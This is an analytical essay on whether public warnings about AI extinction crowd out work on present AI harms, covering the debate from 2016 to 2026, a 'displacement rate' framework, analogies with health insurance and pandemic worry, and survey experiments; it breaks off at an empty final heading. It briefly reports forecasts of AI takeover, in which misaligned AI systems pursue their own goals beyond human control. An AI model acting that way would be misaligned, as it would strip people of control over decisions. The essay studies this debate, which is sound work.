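# Does attention to existential risk from AI crowd out other work? The claim, the evidence and how to test it

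## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Some researchers and public figures believe that artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from people. Critics have objected since at least 2016 that this worry takes attention, money, researchers and political effort away from other problems. The objection became common in 2023, when warnings of extinction reached newspapers and governments, and several prominent people renewed it in the autumn of 2026. It is a claim about cause and effect, but both those who make it and those who deny it tend to give it only a sentence or two.

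### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as people surviving but never again being able to decide their own future. Present harms are harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), lost jobs and injury to children. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, writing in Scientific American in August 2023, added wrongful arrests and wage theft from workers managed by software.

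Two research communities have grown up around these concerns. AI safety research focuses on capable systems that are misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend), misused or beyond anyone's control. AI ethics research focuses on harm to people and groups from systems in use. Writers on the blog Schneier on Security (2023) called the first camp doomsayers and the second reformers. Their example of what troubles reformers was the traumatic, low-paid work that contractors in Kenya did for OpenAI. The two communities have no clear boundary. Someone who tries to stop chatbots from helping swindlers might belong to either, and studies that count the two separate them in different ways.

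Crowding out means that more effort on one problem causes less effort on another than there would otherwise have been. Suppose parents at a school give £1,000 a year to its library. One year some of them start raising money for a music room, and the library receives only £800. Whether the campaign crowded out gifts to the library depends on the counterfactual, meaning what the library would have received without the campaign, which can only be estimated. If the town's largest employer closed that spring, and the library would have received £600 without the campaign, then the campaign helped the library, perhaps because it brought parents to fundraising evenings where they gave to both. This is crowding in, which means that more effort on one problem causes more effort on another. Crowding out can also happen when gifts rise. If the library received £1,100 in a year when it would otherwise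 have received £1,300, the campaign reduced gifts to the library by £200 even though they grew from the year before.

### From 2016 to 2023

*There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature* in October 2016, is an early and unusually careful statement of the worry. Crawford, a scholar of technology's social effects, and Calo, a law professor, wrote it after helping to organise the White House's workshops on AI that year. They were struck that hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using AI systems without any agreed methods for measuring the lasting effects on people. Public debate, they wrote, was dominated instead by hypothetical cases, above all a superintelligent machine that rules or destroys humanity. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who joked that the real problem with computers is that they are too stupid and have already taken over the world.

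Crawford and Calo cited a ProPublica investigation which found that software widely used by judges to predict reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. They also described a model for predicting complications of pneumonia that recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The model was trained on hospital records, in which these patients rarely appeared among those who "required further care" because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care. Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in research on problems like these. They did not ask anyone to stop thinking about distant dangers, and they considered thought experiments valuable but insufficient.

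The argument grew louder and blunter in 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They raised propaganda and the automation of jobs before the possibility that nonhuman minds might replace humanity, and their proposals included watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm. They also cited a 2021 paper by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others, who would become some of the sharpest critics of extinction talk.

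In May 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn publicly of AI's dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that people should recognise when science fiction is presented as science, and turn to today's problems. At the end of the month, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which declares that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to entire societies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

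Replies followed within days. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, spoke at a festival in Berlin in early June. She saw the warnings as an attempt to divert the world's attention from bias, disinformation and mass surveillance to theoretical threats that may never arrive (Meyer, 2023, *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*). Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, complained the same month that a science-fiction story was distracting people from tractable work they could start at once. In late June, *Nature*'s editors published a piece headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and concluded that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk were not constructive (quoted in a critical reply by Price and Connelly, 2023, *Nature and the Machines*).

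Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, stated the causal claim most plainly that October. She argued that when people rank hypothetical existential harms above existing ones, they redirect resources and lawmakers' attention. A few weeks later Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made much the same point about the British government's upcoming AI summit at Bletchley Park. He wanted delegates to concentrate on the danger that generative AI posed to coming elections. In remarks that appear in DailyAI's *Nick Clegg* (2023), he said that worrying about something "out there" takes time away from what is in front of you.

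People can evidently hold that talk of extinction displaces other work and still disagree widely about how much should be done about AI, as Whittaker and Clegg do. Whittaker distrusts the large technology companies and wants the people most at risk of harm to force real regulation on them. Clegg worked for one of those companies and warned against premature calls for regulation. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reports that he likened fears about AI to old moral panics over video games and the bicycle.

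### The claim in 2026

In September 2026, during a surge of coverage that began with a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, the science writer Philip Ball returned to the theme in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He called for urgent legislation against fraud, the generation of child sexual abuse images, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert elections. He accepted that many of the people raising the alarm believe what they say but, citing the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, argued that existential claims may create a smokescreen for real dangers whether or not anyone intends it. In October, Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the public has let the AI industry set the terms of the debate. Gebru had argued in September that stories of extinction distract from present harms (NeoTeo,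 *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today's harms*, 2026). She went further in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), accusing company leaders of using such talk to escape legal liability.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, does not dismiss the danger. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. But he is bothered by the many other things that he thinks are already bound to happen. He wants a policy response to AI's effect on jobs that encourages firms to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and he fears that if the public's alarm narrows to "it's going to kill us all", nobody will be able to talk about anything else. The subjects he considers neglected include benefits as well as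 harms. He says AI is damaging schools but might also become a universal tutor. Whittaker and Ball think the extinction threat is too weak to deserve the attention it gets, whereas Mollick's complaint would hold even if the threat were serious.

### Three versions of the claim

Most of these critics limit their claim to AI. They say that fear of extinction displaces work on present AI harms, but they differ over what kind of work suffers. Crawford and Calo were concerned with researchers, Buolamwini with money and legislation, Clegg with the agenda of one summit, and Mollick with the public conversation. Present harms could get less attention in one of these areas and more in another. For example, newspapers could run fewer stories about biased software in the same year that a foundation doubles its grants for studying it.

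A second version of the claim concerns dangers unrelated to AI. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argued in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023 that making extinction by AI a global priority would probably distract from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. They also proposed a mechanism, which few others have done. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and resources, and that a society's attention tends to concentrate on one issue because people take cues from one another about what to attend to. Critics in the *Washington Post* that summer, whom Price and Connelly quote, similarly accused AI safety enthusiasts of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". This version could be true even if the one about present AI harms is false, because if AI as a whole took news coverage from climate change,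 deepfakes and biased software might well get some of that coverage.

In the last version of the claim, focusing on one remedy for a grave problem weakens the other responses to it. A smoker who expects medicine to cure lung cancer within ten years, for example, may put off quitting. Climate policy researchers ask whether the prospect of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air makes governments slower to cut emissions. They call this effect mitigation deterrence or, more loosely, moral hazard. The equivalent for AI would be a legislature that neglects inspection and liability because it expects engineers to find a reliable way to keep AI systems obedient. Crawford and Calo touched on a similar concern in 2016. They pointed out that commentators' debate over whom a driverless car should hit in an unavoidable collision offered little guidance on whether to invest massively in such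 cars rather than public transport.

In this version of the claim, hope about a problem crowds out work on that same problem, whereas in the two versions about displaced problems, the cause is fear. Someone who considers extinction by AI the most serious danger in the world could make this claim against other people in AI safety.

### What people who prioritise existential risk answer

Few of those who put existential risk first accept that they are competing with everyone else. Price and Connelly, who have both held directing posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also argued that the dangers are connected. If algorithms that addict people to their devices are feeding a mental health crisis, for example, every other threat becomes harder to deal with. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*,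 Brauner and Chan (2023), both doctoral researchers working on AI safety, argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, asked governments and companies to confront the extinction threat while also tackling misinformation and malicious use. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in calling for three American policies to address present and future harms together. The following February it joined The Elders, a group of former political leaders, in a letter that listed ungoverned AI alongside the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons. In effect, all of them are counting on crowding in, where attention to existential risk increases attention to other problems.

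Price and Connelly also argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 commercial flights a day, and if about three a year end in a serious accident, the rate is near one in 10 million. Price and Connelly proposed that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might end the human species. They took no position on whether AI poses such a risk, and doubted only that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to rule it out. If this reasoning is right, attention to existential risk could crowd out other work and still be justified, just as parents could be justified in moving money from a school's library to a roof that is about to fall in.

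Many in AI safety also reject the contrast between today and tomorrow in *Nature*'s headline. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential early paper on AI safety, long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) that by September 2026 he saw a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". He opened a series of lectures in Toronto that November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant a world where AI systems with their own goals make the decisions humans make now, and where a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. Christiano put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%,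 according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

Anyone who accepts those numbers expects the danger of takeover and the loss of jobs to arrive in the same few years, so the choice between them depends on how likely and how bad each is. Most critics do not accept the numbers. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction by AI within a decade above 10%, Ball objected that the figure seemed to come out of thin air and that no one had asked how Hubinger arrived at it.

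## What exactly would have to be true?

Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical harms first redirects resources and lawmakers' attention, but she did not say how much, away from whom, or for how long. A test of the claim has to specify what loses out, whose effort moves, over what period, and compared with what. One testable version is that in the year after the pause letter of March 2023, American foundations gave less to groups working on present AI harms than they would have given if extinction had stayed out of the news. Someone with the foundations' grant records could begin to check this.

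The length of time a study covers can change its answer. An editor might drop a story about deepfakes on the day a famous scientist warns of extinction, then run it the following week. A one-week study would count that as a loss, but a one-year study would not. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a short study of their funding might miss a real loss. The answer also depends on whose effort the study counts, because work on present harms can suffer without anyone abandoning it. A doctoral student who would have studied biased hiring software might choose misaligned systems instead, and a survey of people who already study hiring software would miss this.

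### The displacement rate

The displacement rate is the other work lost because of the added attention, divided by the effort that the attention added on existential risk:

displacement rate = (other work without the attention − other work with it) ÷ effort added on existential risk

A rate of 1 is full crowding out, 0 is none, and a negative rate is crowding in. Both parts of the fraction need the same unit, such as dollars, newspaper articles or years of a researcher's time.

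Suppose that existential-risk work in some country rises from 10 researchers to 40, all because of the attention. Over the same years, other work on AI's harms rises from 50 researchers to 60. If that other work would have reached 66 without the attention, the attention reduced it by 6 researchers while adding 30 on existential risk, and the displacement rate is 6/30, or 0.2. If it would have reached only 55, the attention added 5 researchers to it, and the rate is -5/30, or about -0.17.

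| Other work without the attention | Other work with it | Lost | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 30 | 1 |
| 66 | 60 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 60 | -5 | -0.17 |

In every row, other work grows by a fifth, from 50 researchers to 60, while its share of the total falls from 83% (50 of 60) to 60% (60 of 100). A critic who shows that present harms make up a shrinking share of papers or grants has therefore not shown that anything crowded them out, but growth in work on present harms doesn't refute the critic either.

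Economists have had this argument about American health insurance. Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, expanded over a period when the share of people under 65 with private insurance fell from 70.1% to 62.4%. According to NBER's *Public Insurance Expansions Crowd Out Private Health Insurance*, some researchers concluded that people were swapping private insurance for public. Others pointed out that the share with no insurance had also risen, from 13.7% to 17.5%, and thought that a wider loss of coverage had outweighed the expansions. The percentages are consistent with both explanations. Cutler and Gruber (1995), in *Does Public Insurance Crowd Out Private Insurance?*, estimated that between 50% and 75% of the growth in Medicaid from 1987 to 1992 was associated with a reduction in private coverage, a displacement rate of 0.5 to 0.75. Employers had mostly kept offering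 insurance, but their workers had become less likely to sign up for it, like the doctoral student who never enters the field.

Even a careful estimate depends on how the researcher defines crowding out. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give two figures for children's insurance from the same results. Crowding out is 31% if it means the fall in private insurance as a proportion of the rise in Medicaid, but 49% if it means the share of that rise that did not reduce the number of uninsured children. The figures differ because the falls in private insurance and in the uninsured do not add up to the whole rise in Medicaid. Definitions also matter when counting researchers. If some of the 30 who took up existential risk left jobs in advertising software, a study that counted everyone who was not new to research as a loss to AI ethics would overstate the damage.

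### Is there a fixed pool?

The usual argument for crowding out is that attention and money are finite. A newspaper has only so many pages, so each article about extinction replaces another one. But limited space doesn't determine whether the replaced article would have been about deepfakes, climate change or house prices.

Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) makes a similar point about two neighbouring fields, AI safety and AI ethics, within the larger field of all systematic thinking about AI's effects on society. If the larger field is fixed in size, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains. But attention to AI safety might convince people that the larger field matters, and if that field grows enough, AI ethics ends up with more than it would have had. In terms of the displacement rate, AI ethics gains only if each unit added to AI safety enlarges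 the larger field by more than one unit. Adding 30 researchers to AI safety enlarges the larger field by 24 when the counterfactual is 66 researchers, so AI ethics loses, and by 35 when the counterfactual is 55, so AI ethics gains. Häggström, a mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, concludes that it is "far from obvious" which way the effect should go.

### Confounders and natural experiments

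No one can observe the 66 or the 55. The obvious substitute is to compare the years before and after a surge of attention, but confounders, third factors that affect both of the quantities compared, can distort the result. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the pause letter. It could pass professional exams, which gave people a reason to worry about losing control of AI, and also about fraud and their jobs. If interest in present harms rose that spring, the letter might have contributed to the rise, or it might have made the rise smaller than it would otherwise have been. Confounders can also make crowding in look like crowding out. If a recession cuts foundations' income in the year that extinction is in the news, groups working on biased software could lose grants even though the news coverage was bringing them sympathetic donors.

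In an experiment, researchers deal with this by assigning people to groups at random. They can randomly choose who reads a news article, but not which countries get a year of headlines. The next best thing is a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes one factor almost as if at random. Imagine that well-known scientists issue twenty warnings of extinction over several years, and a few happen to come out on the day of a major earthquake and get hardly any coverage. The earthquakes have nothing to do with AI, so if legislators do less about deepfakes after the widely covered warnings than after the ones that got little coverage, the attention is probably responsible.

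The Medicaid researchers faced a version of this problem. A state's legislators might expand the programme because local employers are dropping their insurance, so the fall in private coverage would be a cause of the expansion. The MIT notes describe an estimate that avoids this problem by using differences in eligibility that did not result from employers dropping insurance. The surge of September 2026 does not avoid it by itself, because a resignation over AI's dangers is likely to come when people have other reasons to worry about AI.

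### The Distraction Argument

Most critics have not set out their reasoning step by step, so in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. They call the result the "Distraction Argument" and do not attribute the whole of it to anyone. Most of these researchers are philosophers, and Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

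The argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, where they call for self-regulation. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to aim their bills at AI systems that do not exist yet. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today. The argument is valid, so anyone who denies that the talk distracts from these harms has to reject a premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

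Investment in generative AI certainly rose, reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the figure for the year before. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it both excited investors and alarmed people about where AI was heading. ChatGPT is a plausible confounder, but that only means the two trends don't prove the critics right. They say there is "no evidence" of a causal effect, which is a reason to look for some. Their argument that extra investment could pay for work on both kinds of harm is stronger.

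They observe that academics, politicians and philanthropists, as well as AI executives, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They also observe that tobacco and energy executives had great influence over policy while playing down the dangers of their products. Wealth and power would therefore explain the prominence of AI executives without any appeal to extinction risk. This may well be right, although a list of signatories reveals little about who influences ministers. They agree that lobbying for self-regulation could take effort away from present harms, but they don't think existential risk is the cause of the lobbying.

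The evidence is thinnest on how companies frame the discussion. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, who in February 2024 called the biased and historically inaccurate output of the company's image generator "unacceptable", and a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that July about agreements which restricted what staff could tell regulators. An apology after a scandal says little about what a company emphasises when it has a choice, and two incidents cannot establish a pattern for an industry. (Whether companies use talk of extinction to avoid regulation is a separate question with evidence of its own.)

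Swoboda and colleagues' main example of a politician is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They add that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples refute the idea that politicians had stopped dealing with present harms, but they do not rule out a displacement rate of 0.2. Legislators had to pass the bill before Newsom could veto it, and they could have spent that time on something else. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that the British summit at Bletchley Park emphasised existential risk. They consider this natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of the loss of habitats.

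They attack the second premise most directly. They argue that attention is not always zero-sum, and that concern about extinction might make people look at many kinds of risk. They rely heavily on Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and whose data from 2023 on internet searches and grants suggested that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. But as the table shows, growth cannot establish how much interest there would have been without the concern about extinction. Häggström cites the same data and warns that it contains many confounders.

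They also concede that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction even if it does not cause significant distraction, and this deserves more weight than they give it. For example, someone worried about bias might want a company to clean prejudice and abuse out of its training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. Displacement rates of 0.05 and 0.6 would both count as some distraction, and the size of the rate matters more than whether it is above zero.

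Swoboda and colleagues' conclusion that the critics' claims are "largely unsupported" is fair, but a different argument could still support the critics' conclusion. None of the four effects is the simple one that Richards and his colleagues described in *Noema*, where people follow one another's attention to a single issue. If that happens, present harms could get less attention even if investors, executives and politicians behave exactly as they would have anyway. The incidents Swoboda and colleagues use are also all from 2023 and 2024, so they aren't evidence about the surge of 2026.

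### What "near" and "far" leave out

Measuring displacement also requires deciding which work belongs on which side. People often sort it into near-term and long-term problems, but Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers were using these words for four different things: how advanced the AI system is, how soon the effects are felt, how certain they are, and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree, and a problem can rank high on one and low on another. For example, a simple, biased system that exists today could make inequality permanent if courts use it for a generation. A chatbot already on sale might help someone make a biological weapon next year, which would be soon and extreme but far from certain.

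Two researchers with identical records could get different displacement rates if one files studies of that chatbot under existential risk and the other files them under present harms. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the sharp division has also led people to neglect issues that fall in between, such as how AI might change whole industries over five to ten years.

The labels can also make people argue about the wrong thing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with a survey to show that experts did not expect such AI soon. Two defenders of Bostrom answered that his argument never depended on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether the problem was important and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

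The terms "long-term" and "short-term" also fit less well than they once did. Häggström proposed dropping "long-term" in 2024, when the forecast time to the decisive advances in AI had shrunk from decades to years. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) add that "short-term" is no better, since bias and discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future.

### When would displacement be bad?

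Even if a perfect study measured the displacement rate, whether that rate was a reason to talk less about extinction would depend on what each kind of work achieves. Suppose the rate is 0.2, so that society gives up one year of research on present harms for every five it gains on existential risk. Someone who thinks a year of research on present harms is worth three on existential risk should still accept the exchange, provided the researchers who supplied the other four years gave up nothing important. At a rate of 1, the same person should refuse it. Someone who thinks research on existential risk is worthless should object to any rate above zero but welcome a negative one, because attention to existential risk would then increase research on present harms.

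So the critics need both a factual premise about displacement and a judgement about priorities. They tend to support that judgement by denying that the danger is real. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards and his colleagues call extinction by rogue AI "extremely unlikely" before concluding that preventing known kinds of suffering should come first. The judgement also involves causes outside AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper on the case for existential risk from AI, notes that doubts about this risk may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

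Even if a risk is large, work on it is worthwhile only if the work is tractable, meaning that more effort would reduce the risk. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who said in 2015 that he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had set foot there, so he did not see how anyone could work on the problem productively. His objection would apply even if the danger were enormous.

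Price (2024), who had joined Connelly in criticising *Nature*'s editorial, replies in *Big bang, low bar* to people who consider the danger too unlikely to bother with. He compares them to the managers who overruled engineers' warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An emergency room investigates many harmless chest pains so as not to miss a heart attack, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent. Because wrongly dismissing a threat to eight billion people would do so much harm, he thinks those who want to set it aside must do much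 more to prove their case than those who want to keep it under review.

The worry is that anyone could then demand attention for any fantasy, as long as it was terrible enough, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for disaster from AI are very far from tiny. His critics do not accept those probabilities, but under his principle they still need to say how unlikely they think disaster is. "Extremely unlikely" could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, and only one in a billion would be low enough to meet the standard he borrows from aviation.

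Still, passing a low bar for being taken seriously does not determine how much effort a danger should get. At Price's crude limit of one in 10 million, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is 800, fewer than many familiar problems cause every year. At Hubinger's figure of 10%, it is 800 million. Both risks pass Price's test, but the first might justify a few specialists and the second a reorganisation of government. Price does not call for postponing work on present harms, and he thinks excluding either kind of risk would be like working with one hand tied behind one's back.

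Grunewald went further and concluded that the argument about distraction was itself a distraction. If people agreed about how large the risks are, he reasoned, they would have little left to dispute, and until they agree, evidence about displacement will hardly change their minds. A negligible risk of extinction would deserve no attention even if that attention displaced nothing. Häggström also thinks that whether the danger is real is perhaps the more crucial question. Bristow and colleagues believe that disagreement over how likely AI is to escape control contributes to disputes about how to divide resources, and even about whether resources are zero-sum.

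Some evidence suggests that the disagreement is mostly about what will happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down arguments about AI by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into chains of premises, and compared guests who reached opposing conclusions. On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts and only 11% were about values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

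Koçak and colleagues studied the guests of a single podcast, however, and they compared optimists and pessimists about one risk at a time. They did not ask anyone to choose between preventing extinction and helping people whom AI already harms, a choice on which values would be most likely to divide them. Bristow and colleagues think that many in AI safety want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while many in AI ethics put the worst off first. Two people could agree that the chance of extinction is 1% and still disagree about what to fund. Grunewald's conclusion also understates the importance of the factual question, because a foundation that takes both kinds of harm seriously would want to know whether a grant for one will take anything away from the other.

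### The claim in reverse

The formula can also be reversed, so that attention to present harms displaces work on catastrophe. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, made an accusation of this sort at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*, he said that large technology companies were shifting attention away from existential risk in order to delay regulation, and compared them to the tobacco industry. He blamed the companies rather than researchers in AI ethics, and said that governments could deal with both kinds of harm.

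Häggström expected to find the two research communities accusing each other equally, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. On the other side, Hinton has called being replaced by a more intelligent machine a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but said in the same sentence that these need to be confronted urgently. Häggström's sympathies may have biased his count, and people in the better-funded field have less reason to complain. A shortage of complaints is also poor evidence about displacement. The rate at which attention to present harms displaces attention to existential risk would have to be measured separately, because it could differ from the rate in the other direction. For example, a newspaper reader alarmed by extinction might go on to read about deepfakes, while a reader who started with deepfakes might feel no need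 to read about extinction.

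## Do warnings of extinction make people less concerned about present harms?

Someone alarmed by a warning of extinction might worry less about deepfakes. This would be an example of what psychologists call the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that becoming more worried about one threat makes people less worried about others because worrying uses up limited emotional resources. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research on the 2008 recession, when economic worries seemed to displace concern about climate change and people expressed more doubt that it was real or severe.

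A related hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, is that paying more attention to one threat leaves less for others. People could pay less attention to a threat without worrying about it less, or the reverse. For example, a woman whose father falls ill may hardly think about her mortgage for a month but might still tell a pollster that it worries her as much as ever.

### Worry and attention during the pandemic

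Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested both hypotheses in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, using the onset of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. A frightening new threat arrived within weeks, for reasons unrelated to public opinion about climate change or terrorism. If worry comes from a finite pool, worry about those older threats should have fallen as worry about the virus rose. The team followed six cities in the United States, Italy and China from December 2019 to August 2020. Their poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reports data from 17.6 million tweets, 82,000 news articles and 20,000 survey responses, with most of the responses coming from people they surveyed repeatedly.

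As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. People who became more worried about the virus tended to be more worried about the climate too. Some of them saw the threats as similar, but this did not fully explain the pattern. Elke Weber, the psychologist who had applied the finite pool of worry to environmental concern in the 1990s, worked on the study. She and her colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

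In the poster's data, when tweets and news articles about COVID-19 increased, those about climate change and terrorism decreased, but those about the economy and unemployment increased. Attention seems to have moved from unrelated threats to related ones. If attention to AI works the same way, talk of extinction could draw attention away from climate change and towards deepfakes and lost jobs. The analogy is imperfect because the pandemic itself caused unemployment, whereas warnings about extinction don't cause deepfakes.

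Evensen and colleagues found much the same in Britain, with the advantage that they asked the same 1,858 people the same questions in April 2019 and June 2020. They detected no change on three of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Over the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

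Concern about AI may be easier to displace than concern about climate change was in 2020. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the decade after the recession, and that beliefs become more stable as people grow familiar with a subject. Most people have been thinking about deepfakes and chatbots for only a few years. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence from other threats mixed and cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

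### Three experiments with headlines

The most direct evidence on AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered the studies, filing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

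One group of participants saw five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group saw five about immediate risks, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would not differ between groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three scales. The first study used a capability scale, which measured how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they replaced it with two scales. The likelihood scale measured how likely people thought the outcome was within ten years, and the impact scale measured how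 significant they thought it would be if it happened. The third study used all three scales.

The headlines about existential risk did make people take existential risk more seriously. On the five-point capability scale, they raised its rating by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of immediate risks were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Change | p | Adjusted p |
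|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so a few would probably pass that test by luck. The adjusted p-values allow for this.

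Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what the critics would predict. But the only increase that stays significant after adjustment is on the capability scale in the first study, a measure that Hoes and Gilardi themselves came to doubt. The one decrease is larger than any of the increases and narrowly misses significance. It is also psychologically plausible, because someone who reads that AI might end humanity could find a biased hiring program less important while thinking AI powerful enough to make such programs more likely. The second study found this combination, with perceived impact down and perceived likelihood up.

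The third study was larger and did not reproduce the decrease. That is a good reason to discount the decrease, since a result that stands out for being extreme usually shrinks when the study is repeated. But the two studies differed in who took part and what they rated. Half the participants in the second study were British. Each participant in the second study also rated only one statement about each kind of outcome, whereas those in the third rated every statement. The control group in the third study therefore read several statements about existential risk in the questionnaire, which may have made it more like the group that had read the headlines.

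### How small a drop can the experiment rule out?

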